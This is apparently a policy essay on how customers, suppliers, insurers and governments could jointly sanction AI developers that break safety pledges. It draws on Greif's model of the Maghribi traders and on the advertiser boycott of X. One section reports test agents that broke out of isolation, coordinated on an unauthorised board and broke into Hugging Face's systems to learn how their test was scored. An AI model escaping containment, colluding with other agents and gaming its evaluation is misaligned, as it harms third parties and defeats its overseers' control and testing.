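# Who could carry out coordinated sanctions against AI developers that break safety pledges

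## Safety pledges, known breaches and what a coordinated sanction is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Since 2023 these companies have made safety pledges, which are public promises about how they will test, secure, release or hold back their models. Governments brokered some of the pledges, but most have no outside enforcer, and a developer that breaks one usually faces no fine or court case.

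One proposed remedy is modeled on the Maghribi traders, medieval Jewish merchants of the Mediterranean who reportedly refused as a group to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. Similarly, the customers, suppliers, insurers, governments and employees a developer depends on could together stop dealing with it if it broke a pledge. They would all need to know what the developer had promised and be able to tell when it had failed to comply, so the exact wording of the pledges matters.

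### What developers have promised

The earliest set of pledges dates from July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Companies promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find faults), share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters someone would need to steal to copy a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report faults, make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study social harms, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change. The preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments requires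 a company to hold back a model that fails its tests.

Nobody is in charge of changing these commitments, and the document has no procedure for amendment or withdrawal. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but a signatory can let one lapse by doing nothing. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report, pointed out on the day they were announced that some commitments called for outside oversight without any detail on who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

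The promises sixteen organisations made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 go further. The UK and South Korean governments announced them, and AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has the full text. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In the framework, the company sets thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable and explains how it will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

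That last clause comes closest to a promise to stop, but the company controls almost every term in it. The company sets the thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and assesses whether a model has crossed them and whether the safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The reporting is largely its own too. For example, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published before the French summit, is the company's own account of its progress.

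The third set of pledges is the frameworks themselves, which each developer writes alone. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, eight set conditions for halting its development, and all twelve provided for their own revision. Anthropic has revised its framework often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of these frameworks a legal duty, which limits how freely a company can drop them.

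### How far companies kept the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had kept their 2023 commitments, using documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

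Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52% in the abstract published with the conference proceedings (other versions of the paper give 53% and 54%). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9% for that commitment, but this is inconsistent with the other figures, because with eleven zeros and a best score of 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

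These scores measure only published evidence of compliance. A company may score zero because it did nothing or because it did the work without disclosing it. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The zeros on weight security are therefore weak evidence of a broken promise.

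High scores can also be misleading. The average for marking AI-made audio and images was 92%, largely because companies that make no such models passed automatically. All sixteen companies got credit for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they were members of one government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The researchers also gave a company credit for a step toward meeting a pledge even when it was doing something else that went against the pledge. Readers also cannot tell from the scores whether a company would have done the same things without signing.

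Much of the difficulty comes from the pledges' wording. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI's bug bounty scheme excluded faults in its models. He also thought the pledge was worded so vaguely that a scheme with such gaps arguably complied. A score of 52% would therefore be little help to a customer or insurer who wanted to punish breaches, but it does show which companies have given little evidence of compliance and can reasonably be asked for more.

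In public debate, people use "broken pledge" for at least three kinds of event that call for different responses: a company fails to deliver what it promised, it changes a promise before it is due, or its systems cause harm that no promise covered.

### Missed promises: xAI and Google in 2025

The Seoul text made breaches easier to spot by setting a deadline, the French summit held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed the commitments, and on 10 February it released a draft framework and promised to revise it within three months. No revision appeared by May. The company published its finished framework on 20 August, about six months after the summit. The draft arguably met the letter of the commitment, but xAI's failure to meet its own deadline as well is hard to excuse.

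xAI was also far from the worst case. Of the sixteen original signatories, six are absent from the list of published frameworks that METR compiled in December 2025: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's list is no official register, and some of these companies may not regard their models as frontier models. Still, ten months after the deadline, more than a third of the signatories had no framework that METR counted.

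Google's case is less clear. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card (a document describing a model's testing and limits) about three weeks later. Critics called the delay a breach because Google had promised the White House a report on every significant new public release and had made a similar promise at Seoul. But neither promise included a deadline for the report, and Google could argue that an experimental version was not yet a full release. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

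Bad publicity was the main penalty in both cases. Despite this, the Pentagon reached an agreement in February 2026 that would allow the military to use xAI's model Grok in classified systems, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

### A promise rewritten before it bound: Anthropic in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, was the model for most of the other frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

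Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It separates measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone. Existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons stayed in place. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights moved to the recommendations. In exchange, the company promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding.

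Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the stricter safeguards without outside help. The underlying difficulty was a collective action problem, because if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, told Transformer that Anthropic would have no real credibility to talk about the risks if it had stopped training frontier models.

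Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepted the logic but objected to the word "cannot", which Anthropic uses throughout the policy for things that, in his view, it *will not* do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They also noted that Anthropic would still largely assess itself. Yet they ended up more favourable to the change than they began, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause and thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep.

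They also pointed out that, from the second version onwards, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The pledge to pause was therefore conditional well before 2026, though Anthropic did little to correct the impression that it was firm.

Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the levels at which the stricter safeguards would have been required. The Seoul commitments do not settle whether this was a breach, because their permission to revise covers every numbered paragraph, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy. Anthropic published its reasons, as the commitments require. Punishing the company would have to rest on a rule that such a pledge may not be weakened at all, or only after notice and outside consent, and no such rule existed. This seems to me the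 most serious of the three gaps, because a developer could avoid ever being in breach by revising its pledge in time.

The consequences were mostly reputational. In July 2026 a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The panel still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. The Pentagon made a serious threat against the company in the week of the change, but for refusing to lift two restrictions on military use of its models.

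### Harm that no pledge covered: the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

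OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

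It is hard to name the pledge that OpenAI broke. The White House commitments call for testing models for hacking ability but do not require that the tests stay contained. The closest clause is probably the one in OpenAI's own framework on "appropriate security controls" during the development of models above a certain threshold, but OpenAI decides what is appropriate. Hugging Face nonetheless suffered an actual break-in, which is a more concrete harm than a late document causes.

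The response was also stronger than in the other cases, though much of it came from OpenAI itself. The company announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An inquiry can lead to a penalty but does not itself impose one.

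### What a coordinated sanction is, and who could impose one

A coordinated sanction is a penalty that several parties impose together on a party that broke a promise, either because they have agreed to or because each expects the others to do it. Usually they refuse to buy from the offender, sell to it, insure it, fund it or work for it. Companies that cancel their subscriptions because a rival product is cheaper are not imposing a sanction, even if many cancel at once.

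Most sanctions over safety pledges would have to come from people the breach did not directly hurt. Economists call this multilateral punishment. When xAI published its framework late, the harm, if there was any, was a slightly higher risk for everybody, and no particular customer lost money.

That makes it tempting to free-ride by letting others bear the cost of a sanction while continuing to deal with its target. Suppose a hundred firms each provide 1% of a developer's revenue. A firm that leaves alone bears the full cost of switching but removes only its 1%. If the developer then starts keeping its pledges, the ninety-nine firms that stayed benefit just as much as the one that left. Each firm would therefore prefer that the others leave, and a developer that knows this has little reason to fear that any of them will.

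For a group to make a believable threat, five conditions have to hold:

- its members recognise the same breach, which in practice requires a trigger, meaning an event or finding that tells all of them that a sanction is due;
- their refusal hurts the developer;
- each member can afford to refuse;
- the group can hold free-riders to the sanction;
- the law allows it.

The candidates follow from what a developer cannot provide for itself.

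| What the developer needs | Who provides it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Consumers, businesses and public bodies | Cancel, or decline to renew |
| Computing power, and the capital to pay for it | Cloud companies, chip makers and investors | Cut off or delay supply, or decline to invest |
| Insurance | Insurers and reinsurers | Exclude AI losses, or attach conditions to cover |
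| Legal permission to operate and sell | Governments and regulators | Fine, restrict or bar the developer |
| Skilled staff | Researchers, engineers and other employees | Resign, or turn down job offers |

Some of these parties have their own reasons not to enforce a pledge strictly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI developers, and Nvidia makes the chips. All four also signed the White House commitments, and none scored above 77% in the study by Wang and colleagues.

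## The Maghribi traders and the merchant guilds: how collective refusal to deal works

Medieval merchants had a problem much like that of an AI developer's customers and suppliers. They relied on promises from people they could not easily watch or sue, and a single merchant who took his business elsewhere posed little threat. The economist Avner Greif has studied two ways groups of merchants may have dealt with this. Among the Maghribi traders, he argues, each merchant had a selfish reason to avoid anyone who had cheated another. Merchant guilds faced a harder problem because a merchant who joined an embargo against a ruler gave up profitable trade, so the guilds needed power over their members.

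### The traders and their agents

The Maghribis came from the Muslim west (Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt), and in the eleventh century they traded all over the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a long and risky voyage to Palermo by having an agent there sell his goods. The agent unloaded the ship, paid the customs duties and bribes, stored the goods, and decided when to sell them, to whom and at what price.

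This gave the agent plenty of chances to steal. He could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant, hundreds of miles away, would struggle to prove it. If merchants expected agents to steal, they would hire none, and both sides would lose the trade.

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the Maghribis solved the problem by forming what he called a coalition. Members hired only other members as agents, and they all understood that none of them would hire an agent who had cheated any member. They also would not hold it against an agent if he cheated someone who had himself cheated a member. A cheat therefore lost his work as an agent and could no longer safely trust agents with his own goods.

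Traders spread news of cheating by letter. In the early eleventh century Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, complained to Joseph ben 'Awkel in Fustat that Joseph had not paid two of Sumhun's creditors. The creditors were writing to traders around the Mediterranean, and their letters, "filled with condemnations", had "reached everyone". *Trading on Reputation*, Reason's review of Greif's book on medieval institutions, retells the episode and suggests that Joseph withheld the money because he thought Sumhun was cheating him.

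### The lowest wage that keeps an agent honest

A merchant can learn from letters that an agent has cheated someone else, but that alone gives him no reason to refuse to hire the agent, who may be skilled and has stolen nothing from him. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, used a simple game-theoretical model to explain why the merchant would still refuse. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, restates the model in slightly simplified form, as follows.

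There are more agents than merchants, and the game has no last period. In each period, a merchant can employ one agent and an agent can work for one merchant. The merchant offers a wage, *W*. The agent either does the job honestly and earns *W*, or cheats and takes a larger sum, *α*, which leaves the merchant with nothing. A merchant fires an agent who cheats him. Honest agents can lose their jobs too, because circumstances force the two to part with probability *τ* in each period.

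Three more quantities complete the model. An agent without a merchant earns *w* per period from other work. Such an agent has a probability *h* of finding a new merchant in any period if his record is clean, but a known cheat has no chance of finding one. Everybody values a payment in the next period at *δ* times the same payment now, where *δ* lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient person.

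Write *V* for the value, in present terms, of holding a job and staying honest, and *U* for the value of being out of work with a clean record. Then:

*V* = *W* + *δ*[(1 − *τ*)*V* + *τU*]

*U* = *hV* + (1 − *h*)(*w* + *δU*)

The first equation adds the wage to the discounted value of next period, when the agent will either still have his job or be looking for another. In the second, the agent either finds a merchant at once or lives on *w* and tries again next period. A known cheat gets only *w* every period, worth *w*/(1 − *δ*) in total.

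An agent who cheats therefore gets *α* now and *δw*/(1 − *δ*) from his later life outside the trade. He stays honest if *V* is at least as large as the sum of the two. The lowest wage that achieves this, *W\**, makes them equal. When outside work pays nothing (*w* = 0), the solution is:

*W\** = *α*[1 − *δ*(1 − *τ*) − *δτH*], where *H* = *h*/[1 − *δ*(1 − *h*)]

The wage rises with *α*, because an agent who could steal more needs a stronger reason not to. It also rises with *τ*, because a job that will probably end soon is less worth protecting, and with the pay for outside work, which makes the punishment less severe. It falls when agents are more patient. It also falls as *h* rises, because a clean record is worth more to an agent who can expect to find another merchant quickly.

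A known cheat has no chance of finding another merchant, so setting *h* to 0 gives the wage that would keep him honest if somebody hired him anyway. That wage is always higher than the wage for an agent with a clean record.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can steal 100, *δ* is 0.9, and outside work pays nothing. Each job has a 20% chance of ending in any period through no one's fault, and an unemployed agent with a clean record has a 50% chance of finding a new one.

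| | Clean record | Known cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a job that just keeps him honest | 100 | 100 |
| Value of being out of work | 90.9 | 0 |
| Present value of next period's prospects | 88.4 | 72 |
| Lowest wage that keeps him honest | 11.6 | 28 |

An agent who cheats gets 100 and nothing afterwards, so honest work must also be worth 100 to him. An agent with a clean record will probably keep his job next period, and if he loses it, he can expect to find another before long. These prospects are worth 88.4 today, so the merchant has to pay him only 11.6 in wages. If an agent who has cheated before loses his job, he will never get another, so his prospects are worth just 72 and his wage must be 28.

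If a merchant hired the cheat for 11.6, a whole career of honest work would be worth only about 42 to the cheat, so he would take the 100 instead. Keeping him honest would require a higher wage, so the merchant saves 16.4 in every period by hiring someone with a clean record. The merchant joins in the punishment because it saves him money, and nobody needs to watch him or appeal to his loyalty.

The saving comes entirely from what merchants expect of each other. If the cheat had the same 50% chance of being rehired as anyone else, he would also stay honest for 11.6, and merchants would have no reason to avoid him. Greif's mechanism sustains itself once merchants believe in it, but the model does not show how they come to believe in it.

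The result also depends on jobs sometimes ending by accident. If *τ* were 0, both wages would be 10, because an honest agent would never need to look for work, so his chances of finding it would not matter. Merchants would then be indifferent between the two men, and Greif described such an equilibrium as resting on a knife-edge.

### Why the victim would fire the cheat

Harbord pointed out a gap in this reasoning. The model explains why other merchants avoid a known cheat, but they can only refuse to hire him once the merchant he robbed has fired him. Suppose each merchant can see only what his own agents do, as Harbord thinks the historical evidence suggests. The victim then gains nothing by replacing the cheat, since a new agent would behave no better at the same wage. If finding a new agent takes any time or money, he will keep the old one. Agents who foresee this will always cheat, so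 the arrangement fails.

Harbord's solution draws on a practice that Greif himself had reported. The Maghribis shunned an agent they thought had cheated until he compensated his victim, then resumed normal business with him. In Harbord's version of the model, the compensation has to be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating but small enough that the agent would rather pay it than stay excluded permanently. The victim now has a reason to act because he receives the compensation.

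Compensation also works better than permanent exclusion when merchants make mistakes. Under permanent exclusion, every false accusation removes a useful agent, and trade collapses once too many agents have a bad reputation. Compensation avoids this loss, but it gives merchants a motive to invent accusations. Harbord suggests that another Maghribi custom may have discouraged false accusations by leaving traders free to cheat a merchant who was himself accused of cheating.

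### Embargoes against rulers

Merchants abroad also had to trust the ruler of the port. A ruler could promise them safety to attract their trade and then seize their goods or fail to protect them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds emerged in the late Middle Ages to make such promises believable. Greif later developed the argument in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

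One merchant's threat to stay away means little to the ruler of a busy port. Suppose a hundred merchants use the port, and losing one would cost the ruler 1 in future taxes. He can seize a cargo worth 50 from that merchant and come out ahead even if the man never returns. He can also choose his victims and leave everybody else alone. Only a threat by many merchants to leave together would protect each of them.

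An embargo, however, makes the merchants who stay more valuable to the ruler. Suppose that ninety merchants leave, and that with only ten remaining, losing one more would cost the ruler 100. He now has good reason to treat the ten well, and they know it, so they can believe his promises, perhaps for the first time. Each of the ninety who left would like to come back on the same terms, so the embargo's success tempts its members to break it.

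An embargo differs from Greif's model of agents mainly in the merchant's incentives. A merchant who avoids a dishonest agent saves on wages, but one who honours an embargo gives up a good bargain. Greif and his co-authors concluded that a guild needed to coordinate its members' response and punish any who traded with the ruler despite the embargo. The ruler could not easily dissolve the guild because its organisation lay outside his territory.

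Coordination was also difficult because agreements were ambiguous, news traveled slowly, and merchants could honestly disagree about whether a ruler had broken his word. If only the victim and a few associates reacted, the ruler lost too little to care.

The Maghribis themselves carried out a successful embargo around 1050, after the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged them a 10% tariff although Islamic law specified 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler withdrew the extra charge. This embargo was comparatively easy to carry out because the tariff fell on all the Jewish traders, they could all see that it exceeded the legal rate, and a rival port was open to them.

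Economists dispute whether a guild had to punish its own members. In von der Fehr and Harbord's *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011), a guild must be able to restrict its membership but needs no means of internal enforcement. Their later paper, *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018), explains why. Rulers of trading centres often paid compensation to merchants they had wronged, and in the model a demand for compensation makes it worthwhile for each merchant to keep to the boycott. If this is right, a group still needs an agreed demand and some control over who belongs, but it can manage with less power over its members than Greif and his co-authors thought.

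### Did the coalition exist?

Nearly all that historians know about the Maghribis comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Fustat. People left old papers there because the papers might contain the name of God. They included thousands of business letters, contracts and court records. The historian Moshe Gil has published 818 documents by or about the traders, most of them letters.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, examined the same documents and concluded that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work. The traders could go to Jewish courts and, if that failed, to Muslim ones. They drew up formal partnerships that set out each partner's investment, his share of the profits and when he had to present accounts. Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. The Maghribis also went into business with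 outsiders, which members of a closed coalition should not have done. In the 2011 journal version, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some of the traders had a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. But the network was open to outsiders and had no clear membership, and the traders combined it with the law much as European merchants did.

Greif had answered the working paper within months, arguing that a quantitative analysis made the evidence for group-wide reputation stronger than he had first thought (Greif 2008). In a longer reply, *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012), he said that he had never denied that the traders used courts, and that the relevant question was whether the courts could stop an agent from stealing goods overseas. He found only four disputes over agency in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, in the works Edwards and Ogilvie cited. He also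 complained that one of the cases appeared thirteen times in their footnotes under nine different descriptions.

Part of the argument concerns Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem suspected of embezzling a Maghribi's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie replied that the accusation was made in court, that it also involved robbing the government, and that the traders who reprimanded him were 315 miles away, much closer than Sicily. Greif answered that the word translated as "court", *majlis*, can mean any hall where people gather, and that Abun only feared the rumours would reach the authorities. Abun wrote in a letter that nobody in the region would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom both sides cite, found that he cleared his name but had little success in keeping his associates or finding new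 ones.

Abun's story is good evidence that an accusation could lose a trader business with people he had never wronged, and it shows that such a punishment can outlast the charge. It is much weaker evidence that a defined group had agreed to shun him. Counting cases will not settle the matter because, as Greif himself notes, people did not deposit papers in the Geniza systematically. The small number of lawsuits and boycotts in the surviving papers may mean that they were rare or merely that few of the records survived.

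The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that reputation helped enforce agreements, and Greif accepts that courts helped define cheating and made it public. The Maghribis are therefore a poor precedent for relying on private refusal to deal without legal institutions behind it.

### Punishment when nobody is sure who cheated

An agent who reported a loss might have been telling the truth. A voyage from Egypt to Sicily took 13 to 50 days, goods were often damaged at sea, and some captains stole from the cargo. *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement* (Hajikhameneh and Rubin, 2017) reports a laboratory test of how well group punishment works under this kind of uncertainty.

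Each session had twelve principals, who played merchants, and twelve agents. They played for twelve periods, and no principal met the same agent twice. A principal could keep a fixed sum or send it to the agent. An agent who received it could take four times that sum or split the proceeds and keep twice the sum. In some sessions, the computer might destroy the principal's share even if the agent chose to split, and the principal would see only that no money had arrived.

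A principal who received nothing could then report the agent, giving him a bad reputation that every later partner could see and that lasted for the rest of the game. Hajikhameneh and Rubin varied the chance of an accidental loss (0%, 5%, 10% or 30%) and whether a report was free or cost money. The two players would never meet again, so a principal who paid for a report did so for the benefit of others.

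With a 5% chance of accidental loss, the players together earned about as much as with no accidents. The accidents destroyed some money, but principals were also more willing to trust agents with bad reputations, which increased trade. The researchers think principals allowed for the chance that these agents had just been unlucky. At 30%, the losses were too great. Principals became reluctant to trade even with agents who had good reputations, and total earnings fell.

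The 5% result is more encouraging for trade than for deterrence. Earnings held up partly because principals stopped shunning agents whom others had reported, so agents who really had cheated also got more business. A developer with a plausible excuse could benefit from its customers' doubts in the same way.

The experiment simplifies reputation. Real reputations come in degrees and can recover, and the researchers expected their strict rule to discourage reporting, so they regard their results as a lower bound on how well such institutions work. The players also had no guild, so they could warn each other about an agent but could not agree to refuse him or punish a principal who dealt with him.

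Kimbrough and Rubin's *Sustaining Group Reputation* reports a related experiment on punishment inside a group. Players knew only which group their partner belonged to, so one person's cheating could damage everyone in his group. The threat of punishment by fellow members was enough to discourage bad behaviour. This gives some support to the idea that a group can discipline its own members with little actual punishment, although the members in this experiment were not asked to give up profitable business.

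### Where the five conditions come from

The models and the historical record together explain why a believable collective threat needs the five conditions.

| Condition | Why a group needs it | How the Maghribis met it, on Greif's account |
|---|---|---|
| Members recognise the same breach | If only the victim and his friends react, the offender loses too little | Letters spread accusations, and courts helped to define cheating |
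| Refusal hurts the offender | He compares what he can gain now with the business he would lose later | A cheat lost future work from every member |
| Each member can afford to refuse | A merchant with nobody else to hire will hire the cheat | Honest agents were available, and cost less |
| The group can hold free-riders to the sanction | An embargo raises the profit from breaking it | Agents: no need, because hiring a cheat was expensive. Rulers: guilds needed more power |
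| The law allows it | A ruler could forbid merchants to act together | The Fatimid rulers let communities largely govern themselves |

The third and fourth conditions can partly substitute for each other. If members profit from refusing to deal, as Greif's merchants did, the group hardly needs to discipline anyone. The more members lose by refusing, the more power the group needs over them, along with an organisation that can exercise it.

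### What carries over to AI developers

A merchant who hired a known cheat put his own goods at risk. A business that buys from a developer after it breaks a safety pledge may face no such risk, as when xAI published its safety framework late. Leaving would have cost xAI's customers money and mainly protected other people. This made them more like merchants deciding whether to honor an embargo than merchants choosing an agent, except that they had no guild.

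Some breaches do threaten the buyer. A company that gives a developer's AI agents access to its computer systems has good reason to worry if the developer cannot contain such agents during a test, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. A breach may also be a sign of general carelessness. Greif's model leaves this out, because in it past cheats have the same character as everyone else and differ only in having less to lose by cheating again. Buyers who see a broken pledge as a sign of a developer's character therefore have a stronger private reason to leave than the model implies. Sanctions are most likely to follow breaches that affect security and reliability, which are only some of the breaches that matter to the public.

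A Maghribi trader could also be the merchant in one deal and another trader's agent in the next, so his reputation and his good relations with the other traders were worth money to him in both roles. Most customers of an AI developer don't depend on each other in this way. A hospital and a bank that buy the same model may never do business together, and neither can easily punish the other for renewing its subscription.

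Buyers also have few developers to choose from. Greif's merchants could avoid cheats only while enough agents had clean records. By July 2026, a customer who counted every weakened commitment to pause as a breach would have had to stop buying from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The shortage is less severe than it would have been for the Maghribis in one respect, because a developer can serve many customers at once. A single reliable developer might be enough if it had the computing power.

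The gain from breaking a promise may also be much larger. In the worked example, an agent who could steal 1,000 instead of 100 would need a wage of 116 to stay honest. A developer that expects a decisive lead over its rivals from releasing a dangerous model early might value that lead more than all the business a group of customers could withhold. It may also be impatient if it thinks a rival will get there first. Both weaken the threat, and the customers cannot change either. They can only increase the developer's loss, by acting in larger numbers or by joining with suppliers the developer would find harder to replace.

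Greif thought that a coalition like the Maghribis' had to stay fairly small, because in a larger one news would spread more slowly and punishment would come later. Reason's reviewer objected that this was a limit of medieval communications, and that adding names to an email list does not slow it down. He was right about speed, but an AI developer's customers can all hear of an event within an hour and still disagree for months about whether it broke a pledge, especially when the developer wrote the pledge and judges its own compliance.

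Some modern trades have dealt with this by letting an arbitrator decide. Hajikhameneh and Rubin cite the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein's work on two of them, diamonds and cotton. Diamond traders settle disputes before arbitrators in their trading clubs, which send the decisions to clubs around the world and can suspend or expel a member who ignores them. In the cotton trade, circulars name firms that refuse to arbitrate. Members therefore don't have to investigate each dispute themselves. An independent auditor's finding could similarly trigger a refusal to deal by AI customers, if developers agreed to the audits and the customers agreed beforehand to act on the results. These arrangements can still weaken, and trust among diamond merchants has declined in recent years.

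A sanction also needs terms for ending it. The Maghribis dealt with a cheat again after he had paid his victim, which gave him a reason to pay and spared them the loss of a useful agent. Hugging Face could in principle name a sum for the damage it suffered. When a developer publishes a safety framework late, there is no identifiable victim, so customers would have to ask for something else, such as publication by a fixed date or an outside review of the model. They would need to agree on the demand before they stopped buying, because otherwise some would return after the first apology while others stayed away.

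Collective refusal to deal depends on what customers and suppliers expect each other to do. In Greif's account, the Maghribi traders avoided a cheat because they were sure that others would too. AI companies' customers have so far had reason to expect others to deal with a company that breaks its pledges, as the Pentagon's agreement with xAI showed. A first sanction would therefore have to succeed without the expectation that let the Maghribis refuse at little loss to themselves, and its organisers would probably need a formal agreement among the participants. If the participants are competing firms, that agreement could break antitrust law.

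## Advertisers who left X and the law on group boycotts

Large companies have already organised as customers around a written standard. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a Belgian trade body, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media to keep its members' advertisements away from harmful content online. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, many members stopped advertising there or spent much less. X sued the federation and several members in August 2024, claiming they had organised an illegal boycott, and the alliance closed two days later. A judge has since rejected X's case, but the alliance has not reopened.

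Customers who agreed to drop an AI developer over a broken safety pledge would be subject to the same law and should expect the same kind of lawsuit.

### A shared standard with no duty to leave

The alliance wrote a "brand safety floor", a list of content that no advertisement should appear beside, such as terrorist propaganda or hate speech. It graded other content by risk, and each advertiser chose how much risk to accept. The standards were voluntary. The judge noted that the alliance had no authority over its members' purchases (RTTNews, *U.S. District Court Dismisses X Corporation's Lawsuit On Alleged Advertiser Boycott*, 2026).

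The alliance therefore helped mainly with the first of the five conditions for a believable threat, by giving members a common description of what was wrong. Leaving X was easy for them anyway, because they could move their advertising to other platforms within days. A company that has built its software around one AI model can't leave as easily.

Advertisers also had their own reasons to leave. Musk cut up to 80% of Twitter's staff, including many of the people who had dealt with harmful content, and refused to give advertisers the assurances they wanted, according to Social Media Today's *X loses lawsuit alleging advertisers' boycott was politically motivated*. In July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Despite this loss, X did not restore its old content rules, though it rejoined the alliance in July 2024, about five weeks before suing it.

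### How X lost in court and the alliance still closed

X claimed that the advertisers had conspired to withhold billions of dollars. According to Mekelburg's *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform*, the companies replied that each had reacted independently to Musk's changes. The lawsuit was draining the resources of the alliance, a small non-profit project, so the federation closed it.

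On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle, of the federal court in northern Texas, dismissed the suit. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* explained that X would have lost even if its allegations were true, so she did not have to decide whether the advertisers had acted together. A private company that sues under antitrust law has to show that it lost money because competition suffered. X had not claimed that the boycott was meant to help a rival platform corner the market for advertising space. Boyle therefore found, quoting earlier cases, that its loss was not "injury of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent". She dismissed the case with prejudice, so X can appeal but cannot file it again. In August 2025 she had also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, partly because it was filed in the wrong court.

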